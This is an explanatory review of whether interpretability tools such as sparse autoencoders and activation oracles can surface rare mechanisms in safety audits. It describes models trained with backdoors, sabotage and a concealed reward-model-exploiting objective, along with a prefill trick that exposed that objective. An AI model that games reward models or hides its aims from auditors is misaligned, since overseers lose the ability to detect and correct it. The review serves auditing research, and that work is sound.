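# Do interpretability tools find the rare internal mechanisms that matter in a safety audit?

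## What an audit needs from an interpretability tool

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining what happens inside it. It is needed because developers design the training process, but the network learns its own inner mechanisms. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand these mechanisms.

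One hoped-for use of interpretability tools is in safety audits, which investigate whether a model has undesired objectives or behaviours, and what causes them. An auditor might be looking for a hidden objective, a backdoor (a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input), or a harmful change from fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose. Any of these may be a very small part of what the model computes. But researchers mostly grade interpretability tools on how well they explain a model on average, and a tool that does well on average may not find what the auditor is looking for.

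### Activations, layers and kinds of access

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each token passes through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds a list of numbers, or vector, for the token, called its activation at that layer. The list has 512 numbers in the small research model Pythia-70M and several thousand in a large model. The main channel between layers is called the residual stream. As *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) explains, each layer computes something from the vector in the stream and adds the result back, and the model turns the final vector into a prediction.

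An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as an arrow, with a length and a direction, in a space with one dimension per number. Most of the tools below assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that the activation extends further in that direction when the concept is more strongly present. Sharkey and colleagues find decent support for the claim that some concepts work this way, but in at least some models, not all of them do.

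Auditors differ in how much of this they can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor can only query the system and read its output, from white-box access, where the auditor can also inspect the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations. It adds a third category, "outside-the-box" access to training methods, data and documentation. Black-box tools allow much more than asking the model a question. An auditor can write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue, or have the model write the user's next message, in case that message reveals something the model's own replies conceal.

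Black-box evidence is faithful to how a system behaves because it is the system's behaviour, an advantage white-box evidence lacks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes this point in arguing that an audit should have at least black-box access. But the auditor has to find an input that triggers the misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves only when someone mentions a certain company, a thousand conversations about other things will look fine. The argument for white-box tools is that the cause may be detectable in the activations even when the output looks normal.

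### How a sparse autoencoder works

Reading an activation one number at a time fails because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has numbers, but since few concepts are present at any one moment, it can give each one its own direction and let the directions overlap a little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo this overlap.

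It works in four steps.

1. Researchers run the model over a large body of text and save the activations from one layer. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion of them.
2. An encoder multiplies each activation x by a matrix, adds an offset and sets every result below a threshold to zero. What comes out is a list f that is much longer than x and almost entirely zeros.
3. A decoder holds one direction for every entry in f. It scales each direction by its entry and adds them up, together with a constant, to get a reconstruction x̂.
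4. Training compares x̂ with x and adjusts both halves to bring down a single number, the loss.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, start from this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the number of non-zero entries in f multiplied by a constant λ, which sets how much accuracy the SAE should give up to have fewer non-zero entries. The earlier SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) penalised the sum of the entries instead of their number. For the SAEs they released, McDougall and colleagues changed the second term to penalise the squared gap between the count and a chosen target, and added a smaller penalty on features that are active very often.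 Their single-layer dictionaries have from about 16,000 to a million directions, with targets of between 10 and 150 active directions per token.

Each direction in the dictionary, together with its entry in f, is a feature. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, but features have no names after training, so someone has to work out what each one responds to.

The loss does not account for the model's behaviour or for whether the model uses a direction, and these omissions matter most for an audit. The loss also depends on the text used in step one. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case where SAEs trained on ordinary web-style text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had them. Refusal is a common behaviour in chat models, yet an auditor using the web-text SAEs would have struggled to see it.

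### The logit lens, steering and activation oracles

The logit lens needs no training. A language model's last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Applying the same matrix to an activation from a middle layer gives a ranked list of tokens, roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The output is single tokens, so the method suits some secrets much better than others.

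Steering changes activations instead of reading them. The simplest method, described in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, is to run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate", subtract one activation from the other, and add the difference back in while the model writes. More careful versions average the difference over many pairs. An auditor can build a direction from honest and dishonest answers, add it to the model's activations, and see whether the answers change. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the same edit can have different effects in different contexts, because its downstream effects depend on what else the model is computing.

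An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in words about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) write a prompt that contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, they add the other model's activation v to the oracle's own activation h, rescaling v to the length of h: h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖. They train the oracle on about a million examples of routine tasks, in which it answers questions about the instructions a model received, makes yes-or-no classifications, or predicts the words just before or after the given activations.

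The oracle can, to some extent, answer kinds of questions it was not trained on. On a set of 20 models that each hint at a secret word without ever saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes one difficulty in interpreting such results, which is that an oracle can do well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that text alone. Such an answer adds nothing to what the auditor could have read in the transcript. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are a closely related tool in which one model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from those words.

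### How researchers score explanations

The basic score for an SAE is variance explained, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − m‖²)

Here m is the average activation. An SAE that always returned m would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. A second test replaces the real activation with the reconstruction as the model runs and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Sharkey and colleagues report that when GPT-4 ran on reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, it predicted text only as well as a model with a tenth of its training compute.

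Another family of scores measures whether the features make sense to people. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline in which one language model is shown 40 short passages on which a feature is active and writes a label for the feature. A second model then uses the label to pick out which of several new passages the feature is active on. If the label is good, most of the guesses are right. In SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs, the label score is the share of correct guesses. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an average score of 0.84 for a widely used SAE, with very little change between runs.

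An auditor can conclude less from the 0.84 score than it seems. The test draws features at random from the dictionary, so the score describes a typical entry, and a concept with no entry cannot lower it. The test also misses some features that are in the dictionary. In one dictionary of 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 30% were active fewer than 200 times in a sample of 10 million tokens and 15% were never active, which leaves few or no examples to write a label from. For rare concepts, a missing feature is probably a bigger problem than a poor label, because McDougall and colleagues found that less frequently active features tend to be slightly easier to label.

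Another, more basic reason for caution is that SAEs fitted to models with random weights, which have learned nothing, in many settings got label and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained models (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*).

Bricken and colleagues closely examined a feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. They checked its specificity (whether the text is Arabic when the feature is active) and its sensitivity (whether the feature is active when the text is Arabic). Of the tokens on which the feature was active, 81% were Arabic script, rising to 98% where it was strongly active. Its sensitivity was less consistent. It missed instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, because a different feature covered them. An auditor who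 checked only the first feature and found it inactive could wrongly conclude that the text contained no Arabic.

### Three senses of "rare", and what a missed concept costs

A concept can be rare because it seldom occurs in training data (the model's or the tool's), because it is seldom active once people use the model, or because it takes up a small share of the activation even when it is present. A concept can easily be rare in one of these senses without being rare in the others. Arabic script is scarce in the training data of Bricken and colleagues' model, but when someone writes to a model in Arabic, it is present in nearly every token. A secret loyalty might fill thousands of fine-tuning examples and then become active only when the conversation turns to one country. A model could conceivably keep track, on every token, of whether it is being tested, using a thousandth of the activation's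 squared length to do so. A tool with good average scores could miss a mechanism that is rare in any of these senses, but the reasons and remedies would differ.

The effect on variance explained is easy to work out. Take a concept that is active on 1 token in 100,000, and suppose that on those tokens it makes up 10% of the activation's squared length. That is a big component, in no way faint. Now suppose the SAE misses it completely. To keep the sum simple, let activations be about equally long on all tokens with an average near zero, and let the missing part be at right angles to the SAE's other errors. The loss in variance explained is then

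0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001

Missing one such rare concept lowers an SAE's score from 0.8 to 0.799999, and missing a thousand lowers it to 0.799. Missing a single common concept, active on one token in ten and accounting for only 1% of the squared length on those tokens, also lowers the score by 0.001.

The same calculation applies during training, since the reconstruction term in the loss is what variance explained measures. A dictionary has a fixed number of entries, and an entry lowers the loss much more if it represents a common concept. Chanin builds this expectation into a synthetic test with 16,384 known features, some far more frequent than others, where an SAE with room for 4,096 should learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent. How closely real dictionaries follow this pattern has to be measured.

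More data helps only up to a point. In 8 billion training activations, a concept present on 1 token in 100,000 appears 80,000 times, which should be enough to learn it from if the dictionary has space. But a concept that becomes active only after a backdoor trigger won't appear at all if the text doesn't contain the trigger. Missing that concept then adds nothing to the training loss, however often it is active in real use.

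### Finding the concept and finding the mechanism

Suppose an auditor checking whether a model flatters its users finds an SAE feature labelled "flattery". This is weak evidence that it does, because any model that can write a scene with a flatterer in it presumably represents flattery somehow. The auditor would need to show that the feature becomes active when, for example, a user shares a mediocre poem, and that its activity makes praise more likely. The mechanism is the whole chain of causes from an input, through the model's representation of the concept, to the behaviour.

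SAEs identify concepts at best. Sharkey and colleagues point out that mechanisms are in the weights and the operations that layers perform, while an SAE describes the activations passing through them. Getting from features to mechanisms takes further work, usually intervention. Bricken and colleagues set their Arabic feature to zero and found that the model got worse at predicting Arabic script. They also fixed it at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, and the output changed as the label would suggest.

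An edit can change a model's output without showing how the model normally produces it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a counterexample from Makelov and others in which a direction has two parts. One part tracks the concept but has no connection to the output, while the other strongly affects the output but is normally inactive. An edit along the combined direction passes the signal from one part to the other and changes the answer through a pathway the model never uses on its own. An edit can also fail to reveal a feature the model does use, because switching it off may change nothing if a second pathway produces the same behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore call for more than a successful edit before anyone claims a mechanism, including tests of alternative pathways and checks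 that the effect does not come from the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error.

An auditor does not always need to know the full mechanism. A feature that leads the auditor to the right suspicion is useful even if its causal role is unclear, provided the auditor can then confirm the suspicion by talking to the model. The full mechanism matters more when the behaviour is hard to trigger, or when the developer wants to know whether a fix has removed the cause or only the symptom.

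### Model organisms, recall and false alarms

To test whether a tool would catch a hidden flaw, researchers need models whose flaws they already know, so they train models to have particular flaws. Such a model is called a model organism, and its flaw is called the planted behaviour. Auditors who have not been told what the flaw is can then try to find it.

There are two common ways to do the planting, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses both. In transcript training, the model learns from conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour. *AuditBench* used 3,000 of these per behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations to keep the model normal the rest of the time. In synthetic document training, the model learns from invented documents, 40,000 per behaviour in *AuditBench*, without any demonstrations. The documents report that a model with a certain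 name behaves in a certain way, and the trained model behaves that way when told it is that model. The choice of method could well affect what there is to find. Training on 40,000 descriptions of a behaviour teaches a model to put that behaviour into words, which may help a tool that translates activations into words in a way that would not carry over to flaws that arise differently.

Unlike an SAE, an audit is scored on recall, the share of relevant items that the auditor finds. There may be only one planted behaviour, or a handful of relevant features among hundreds of thousands. If the auditor misses the only backdoor, the audit has failed, even if the tool explained everything else.

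An audit needs a tool with high precision as well as high recall, because a tool that flagged every feature would have perfect recall. If a dictionary has 256,000 features, five of which matter, and a screening method catches all five but also wrongly flags one feature in a thousand, the auditor has about 260 features to investigate, and 98% of them are false alarms. Common tests do not always penalize false alarms. In AuditBench, the auditing agent ends with ten guesses and succeeds if any one of them describes the planted behaviour, so nine wrong guesses don't lower its score. In a real audit, somebody would have to follow up all ten without knowing whether there was anything to find.

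Tools that answer in fluent sentences make the problem worse, because a wrong answer reads just as well as a right one. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that oracles give answers without a confidence estimate. For free-text answers, their best method of estimating confidence was to ask the oracle the same question twenty times and measure how often the answers agreed.

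The direct way to measure false alarms is to include some harmless models in the test. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained for sabotage and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But with only two harmless models, a method that wrongly flags half of all harmless models would still clear both one time in four.

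## Sparse autoencoders and rarely seen concepts

An SAE can score well on average even if its dictionary lacks rare concepts. To check for these concepts, some researchers have searched the dictionaries of SAEs trained on real models for concepts that the models can demonstrably use. Others have built artificial activations from known directions and counted how many an SAE recovers. In both kinds of test, SAEs found common concepts far more reliably than rare ones.

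### Where the entries go

In the earlier example, giving the rare concept its own entry would raise variance explained by only 0.000001. Suppose another concept occurs on 1 token in 1,000 and already has an entry. If a second entry, for a narrower version of that concept, improves the fit on those tokens by 0.2% of the squared length, variance explained rises by 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000002, twice as much. Training may therefore use a spare entry to describe a common concept in finer detail before adding one for the rare concept.

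A larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) can use its extra features to split concepts that a smaller one already represents, as well as to represent new ones. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two features in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no apparent counterpart in the smallest.

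### How common a concept has to be

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found features in their largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs. To look for a concept, they gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote a label for each feature, and a person judged whether any label specifically identified the concept.

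They then compared coverage with frequency for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 names in each category. Names that were common in a sample resembling the SAE's training text almost always had a feature, while very rare names usually had none. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, meaning features active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

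| Features in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Live features | Frequency for an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million | slightly below 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | slightly below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | slightly below 1 in 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest but reaches concepts only about 11 times rarer, because most of its features are dead. The count of dead features may be a little too high, because a working feature for something that occurs once in 50 million tokens would be inactive throughout a 10-million-token sample about four times in five, and would be counted as dead.

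Templeton and colleagues extend the trend to estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion live features to represent a concept seen once in a billion tokens. They suggest the pattern may reflect Zipf's law, under which the millionth most common item is ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth.

I expect the 60% figure for boroughs is somewhat low, since a borough's feature would count as missing if it were only the sixth most active. Features that matter can rank much lower. When the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was among the five with the most effect on the answer but only the 70th most active across the prompt.

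A reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York state. An auditor reading the features one at a time could easily overlook such a combination.

The relation is harder to apply to a hidden objective, because the test used single-word names that a program could count, and no single word stands for "gives worse advice to customers of a rival company". The SAEs' training text also closely resembled Sonnet's own, so the experiment cannot distinguish whether the SAE was trained on too few examples of a rare concept or the model itself never formed a distinct direction for it.

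### Counting recovered features

Artificial data removes some of this uncertainty. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations of 100 numbers, each by adding together about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200 random ones. They gave each SAE 3,200 entries, enough for every direction. In the more realistic version of the test, the most common direction appeared in about 1 in 16 samples and the rarest in about 1 in 316,000.

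All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest entries for each activation and sets the rest to zero. Almost all the directions the SAEs recovered were among the most frequent.

Korznikov and colleagues blame the reconstruction objective for favouring frequent features. But in their other experiment, where every direction was equally frequent, only TopK recovered most of the directions (99.9%). The other three designs recovered almost none, while still explaining about 67% of the variance, so unequal frequencies can't be the main reason they failed. The evidence about rarity is clearer for TopK, which recovered less than half of the directions when the frequencies were unequal. However, a direction that is active once in 316,000 samples provides few examples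 to learn from, and the test does not separate that problem from competition between common and rare directions.

The percentages may not carry over to language models. The artificial data had 20 active directions in 100 dimensions, which is much more crowded than the 10 to 150 active features that McDougall and colleagues aimed for in activations with thousands of dimensions. On the other hand, the artificial directions were active independently, and Korznikov and colleagues expect the correlations in real models to make recovery harder.

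Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger artificial test that includes such correlations and hierarchies of concepts. They too found that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better features. One SAE design, Matching Pursuit, improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true ones. They also found a trade-off between precision and recall that depends on how many features are active at once. Developers usually choose this number with reconstruction in mind.

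### What the reconstruction leaves out

If rare concepts are missing from the dictionary, some trace of them should be in the reconstruction error, x − x̂. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied this error in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. It used about 150,000 activations to fit a linear formula that predicts the error from the original activation, then tested the formula on another 97,000. The formula predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vector, depending on the SAE, which would not be possible if the error were random noise. A similar formula predicted 70–95% of the variation in the error's size.

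In the middle layers, at a fixed level of sparsity, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part stayed about constant. Engels and colleagues infer that concepts the SAE has not yet learned are mostly in the part that shrinks. To check this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were harder to label. But adding either part back into the reconstruction improved the model's text predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part, so the unpredictable part also affects the model's output. Larger dictionaries of the same kind may never capture it.

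An auditor can easily calculate the error for any token by comparing the activation with its reconstruction, but the error may not reveal that a concept is missing. Templeton and colleagues report only that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, which could leave up to 35% unexplained on average. A missing concept that adds another 10% on a few tokens would probably not stand out against that. Engels and colleagues also found that large and small SAEs mostly have high error on the same tokens, so training a second, larger SAE and looking for differences between the two may not help much.

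### Whether the usual scores would expose a gap

Label scores are no better than variance explained at revealing what an SAE has missed. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with the trained weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they also ran the trained model on fresh noise in place of each token, so the same word never had the same representation twice. On the largest model, label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance.

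Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and found that trained and random models differed. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract concepts. In random models, features remained tied to one or a few tokens. A label like "the word *bank*" can be accurate and get a perfect score, but a dictionary full of such labels would be of little use to someone looking for a hidden objective.

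Korznikov and colleagues ran a related check on trained models by making part of the SAE random. In one version, they let each decoder direction move no more than about 37 degrees from its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, this SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal one. In a comparison using another SAE design, the average label score was 0.88 for the partly random SAE and 0.90 for the normal one.

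This baseline is less random than its name suggests. A direction that can turn 37 degrees has 36% of its squared length free to fit the data, which is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, variance explained fell to 58%. Yet the fully frozen version still matched the normal SAE, at 0.70, on a test of how well a single feature can identify a labelled concept such as sentiment or language. With more than 70,000 random directions, some will line up with a common concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the scores on these grounds but do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing.

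Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and compared them on eight measures to test whether better scores lead to better practical results. SAEs that reconstructed activations better were not reliably better at other tasks. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading designs but was much better at keeping separate concepts in separate features. Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features generally improved reconstruction and label scores but made most designs worse at isolating concepts.

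One reason sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can miss rare concepts is feature absorption. An SAE with separate features for "mammal" and "pig" needs both to describe a pig, but it can use one fewer if the "mammal" feature activates for every mammal except pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a hypothetical feature for words starting with S that works on 95% of them and fails on the rest for no apparent reason. In an audit, a general "deception" feature could be inactive during one kind of deception because a narrower feature has absorbed it. The auditor would then have to know about the narrower feature to detect that deception with the SAE.

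Some of SAEBench's measures are unreliable. One of them, spurious correlation removal, tests whether switching off a few features removes an unwanted association, such as gender in a classifier meant to identify professions. Chanin applied it to artificial data and found that a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. This weakens part of the evidence that larger dictionaries isolate concepts worse, though the absorption results are separate and Chanin did not audit them. Chanin had to leave the less frequent features out of this test because they did not occur together often enough to provide examples. Tests on real models are similarly limited because they require labelled examples, so they use concepts such as professions, languages and product categories, for which many examples are easy to find.

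### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs could help detect users with harmful intentions. They compared SAE features with a linear probe. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights fitted to labelled examples. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets. The test prompts included new jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals) and harmless requests about harmful-looking text, such as an instruction to repeat it in capital letters.

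The linear probe was nearly perfect on the new prompts, with a score above 0.999, where 1 means that it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Classifiers using about 20 SAE features could fit the training examples but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training examples well. The team had expected SAEs to do well on the new prompts because a classifier using only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

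Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. Its score on the new prompts was 0.048 lower, so the SAE had discarded some relevant information. They offer several possible explanations for the overall result, including that features are missing and that "harmful intent" is a mixture of many concepts with no simple counterpart in the model. Whatever the explanation, the SAE represented harmful intent poorly, and since that is not an obscure concept for a chat model, there is little reason to be confident that an SAE would represent rarer concepts well.

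After these results and those of other groups, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. It judged that SAEs were unlikely to be a "game-changer" and that the field had probably invested too much in them, but it kept them as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour.

They also recommended weighting label scores by how often each feature is active, because in an average over all features, many rare, easily labelled features can outweigh a few common ones that nobody can interpret. This weighting is sensible for understanding a typical prompt, but it makes the problem worse for an audit, because the features that matter most may be active so rarely that they barely affect the score.

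### Larger and more specialised dictionaries

The obvious way to try to recover the missing boroughs is to train a larger SAE. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 16 million features on GPT-4. Larger SAEs generally did better on their measures of feature quality, which included whether the SAE recovered features they expected to exist. In the Claude 3 Sonnet results, larger SAEs also captured rarer concepts.

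Training an SAE to capture rarer concepts is difficult because it takes much more compute. Templeton and colleagues note that the compute required grows with the number of features multiplied by the amount of training data. If an SAE needs to see each concept a certain number of times, the data must also grow in proportion to the number of features. Reaching concepts ten times rarer would then take about a hundred times as much compute, before allowing for dead features.

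An option that takes less compute is to make the concept more common in the SAE's training data. If a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of web text but once in 10,000 tokens of medical conversations, for example, an SAE trained on those conversations might need only tens of thousands of live features to represent it. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* made a similar argument, citing an SAE trained only on chess data. Better evidence for this argument comes from the refusal features that appeared in SAEs trained on chat transcripts but not in those trained on web text.

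The harmful-intent experiment partly supports this approach. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap between the SAEs and the linear probe. But when Smith and colleagues also added the probes' training prompts, they saw no significant further improvement. More examples of the target concept do not always produce a better feature for it, at least when the SAE has already been trained on plenty of related text.

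Specialised data would also help much less if rare concepts are missing because the model has no distinct direction for them, which the Claude 3 Sonnet experiment could not rule out. And the auditor has to choose the right domain, which is feasible when the concern is biological weapons or fraud but much less so when the auditor has no idea what to look for.

### Discovering a concept and detecting a known one

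Defenders of SAEs see their main advantage in that last situation. A linear probe can only detect a concept that someone has already thought of and collected examples of. An SAE produces its features without a list of concepts, so an auditor browsing the labels may find something unexpected. On this view, detecting harmful intent is the wrong task for evaluating SAEs.

Smith and colleagues had one success of this kind. They noticed that one of the best SAE features for separating their harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions and the harmful one contained only instructions, so a classifier could do well by checking the punctuation. They fixed this and other accidental differences before running the main comparison, so the linear probe benefited from a discovery made with SAEs.

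The discovery may not have required an SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used simpler methods to find similar flaws in datasets, such as training a linear probe and reading the texts it responded to most strongly. They also found that adding SAE-based classifiers to ordinary ones gave no consistent improvement.

The question-mark feature was also easy to find in one respect, because it was active on a large share of the prompts. An auditor browsing the dictionary can only find concepts that have an entry, and the frequency results suggest that the rarest concepts are the least likely to have one. SAEs are therefore better suited to finding unexpected concepts that are common than ones that are rare. An auditor might still find a rare objective through more common features related to it, much as two broader features can together identify New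 York City, but would have to recognise the combination.

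## The blind audit of a model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective without knowing what to look for. One group of Anthropic researchers trained a model to have such an objective, and three of the four auditing teams found it. The fastest team used SAEs and took 90 minutes, but a simple search of the training data would have led to the same evidence.

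### How the researchers made the model

The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which are models that imitate human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a chatbot to give answers that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot can raise its score by exploiting them instead of being more helpful.

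Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors of this kind, which they called biases. In one, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette. In another, they prefer Python code whose variable names break the language's naming convention.

The researchers first taught these biases to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, by training it on synthetic documents. The documents looked like blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts, and described the biases as established facts. This training did not make the model exploit the biases, so the researchers used a second phase of training to reward it for exploiting 47 of the 52. They left the other five out of this phase.

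At this point the model's answers readily revealed that its objective was a high score, so the researchers also trained it to conceal this. One of the 52 biases helped. According to that bias, reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in RLHF affect a model's behaviour, so concealing the objective was also a way to get a high score.

### Checking that the model had an objective

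The five held-out biases test whether the model learned only the 47 odd habits it was trained on. One was reward models' supposed preference for poems followed by a second rhyme about the poem. The researchers never rewarded the model for writing these rhymes, but it wrote them more often as training on the other biases went on. Marks and colleagues argue that nothing connects the 52 behaviours except the model's knowledge that reward models like them, so the model must be doing whatever it believes will score well.

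The documents also described language models exploiting these biases, so another possible explanation is that the model learned to behave like them without having high scores as its objective. The held-out biases can't rule this out because they appeared in the same documents.

A second test is better because it uses biases the model had never encountered. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and then asked about a different article. In some versions the preference belonged to reward models, and in others to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) reports that the gap between how often the model followed the preference in the two cases widened by 11 percentage points over the Haiku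 model's training. This is good evidence that the model had learned something general about reward models, though 11 points is a modest change for a model whose central aim is supposed to be pleasing them.

### The rules and the four teams

A strict information barrier separated the group that trained the model from the auditing teams. The teams knew that something might be wrong with the model, but not what it was or how the model had acquired it. After a period of open investigation, each team received a description of one of the 52 behaviours. It then had to explain the root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to say that the model exploited systematic errors in reward models and list all of the biases.

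| Team | Model weights | SAEs | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | solved in 1.5 hours |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | solved in 11 hours |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | solved in 6 hours |
| 4 | no | no | no | failed after more than 70 researcher-hours |

The teams' times are measured in different ways. Team 2's 11 hours are elapsed time, while team 4's 70 hours are the total across its members. A single researcher produced team 1's result.

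The grading favoured teams that had the training data. A team could work out from conversations alone that the model was trying to please a reward model, but it would struggle to list 52 unrelated biases, some of which appear only when a user asks for a poem or writes in a particular language. The training documents listed all of them. Each winning team found these documents and could then read about the biases there or ask the model what it knew about them.

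### How the teams found the documents

Team 1 started with prompts about the model, such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", rather than with one of its odd answers. The team looked at which SAE features were active on these prompts. One feature was most active on training passages about reward-model biases, which came from the invented documents. The feature therefore gave the team both a reason to suspect that the hidden objective involved these biases and evidence that it did.

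Team 2 had the same tools but took more than seven times as long. The game also showed that auditors can use SAEs by starting from the model's visible habits. Auditors who chatted with the model soon noticed strange answers, including chocolate in a sushi recipe. The model's explanation was that chocolate added depth of flavour. When auditors used SAEs to examine how the model represented descriptions of these habits, they found features that connected habits that looked unrelated in conversation and were also active on the documents about reward-model biases.

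Team 3 had no SAEs and found the documents through prompting and keyword search. One prompting method that worked in the game was to write the start of the model's reply as a private planning note that broke off after "I should remember not to mention". The model sometimes finished the sentence by mentioning reward models. The phrase "reward model" is unusual enough that an auditor can then search the training data for it directly.

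The times don't show that SAEs made teams faster. The two teams with SAEs took 6.25 hours on average, and the team without them took 6. With so few teams, the average could easily hide a real advantage, but team 1's 90 minutes could also be mostly due to luck or skill.

The difference between the winners and team 4 looks clearer, and Marks and colleagues conclude that access to training data was crucial. But team 4 also lacked the weights, so the game cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of access. And if one of the four teams was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as less experience, there was a one in four chance that it would be team 4.

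### What a text search could have done

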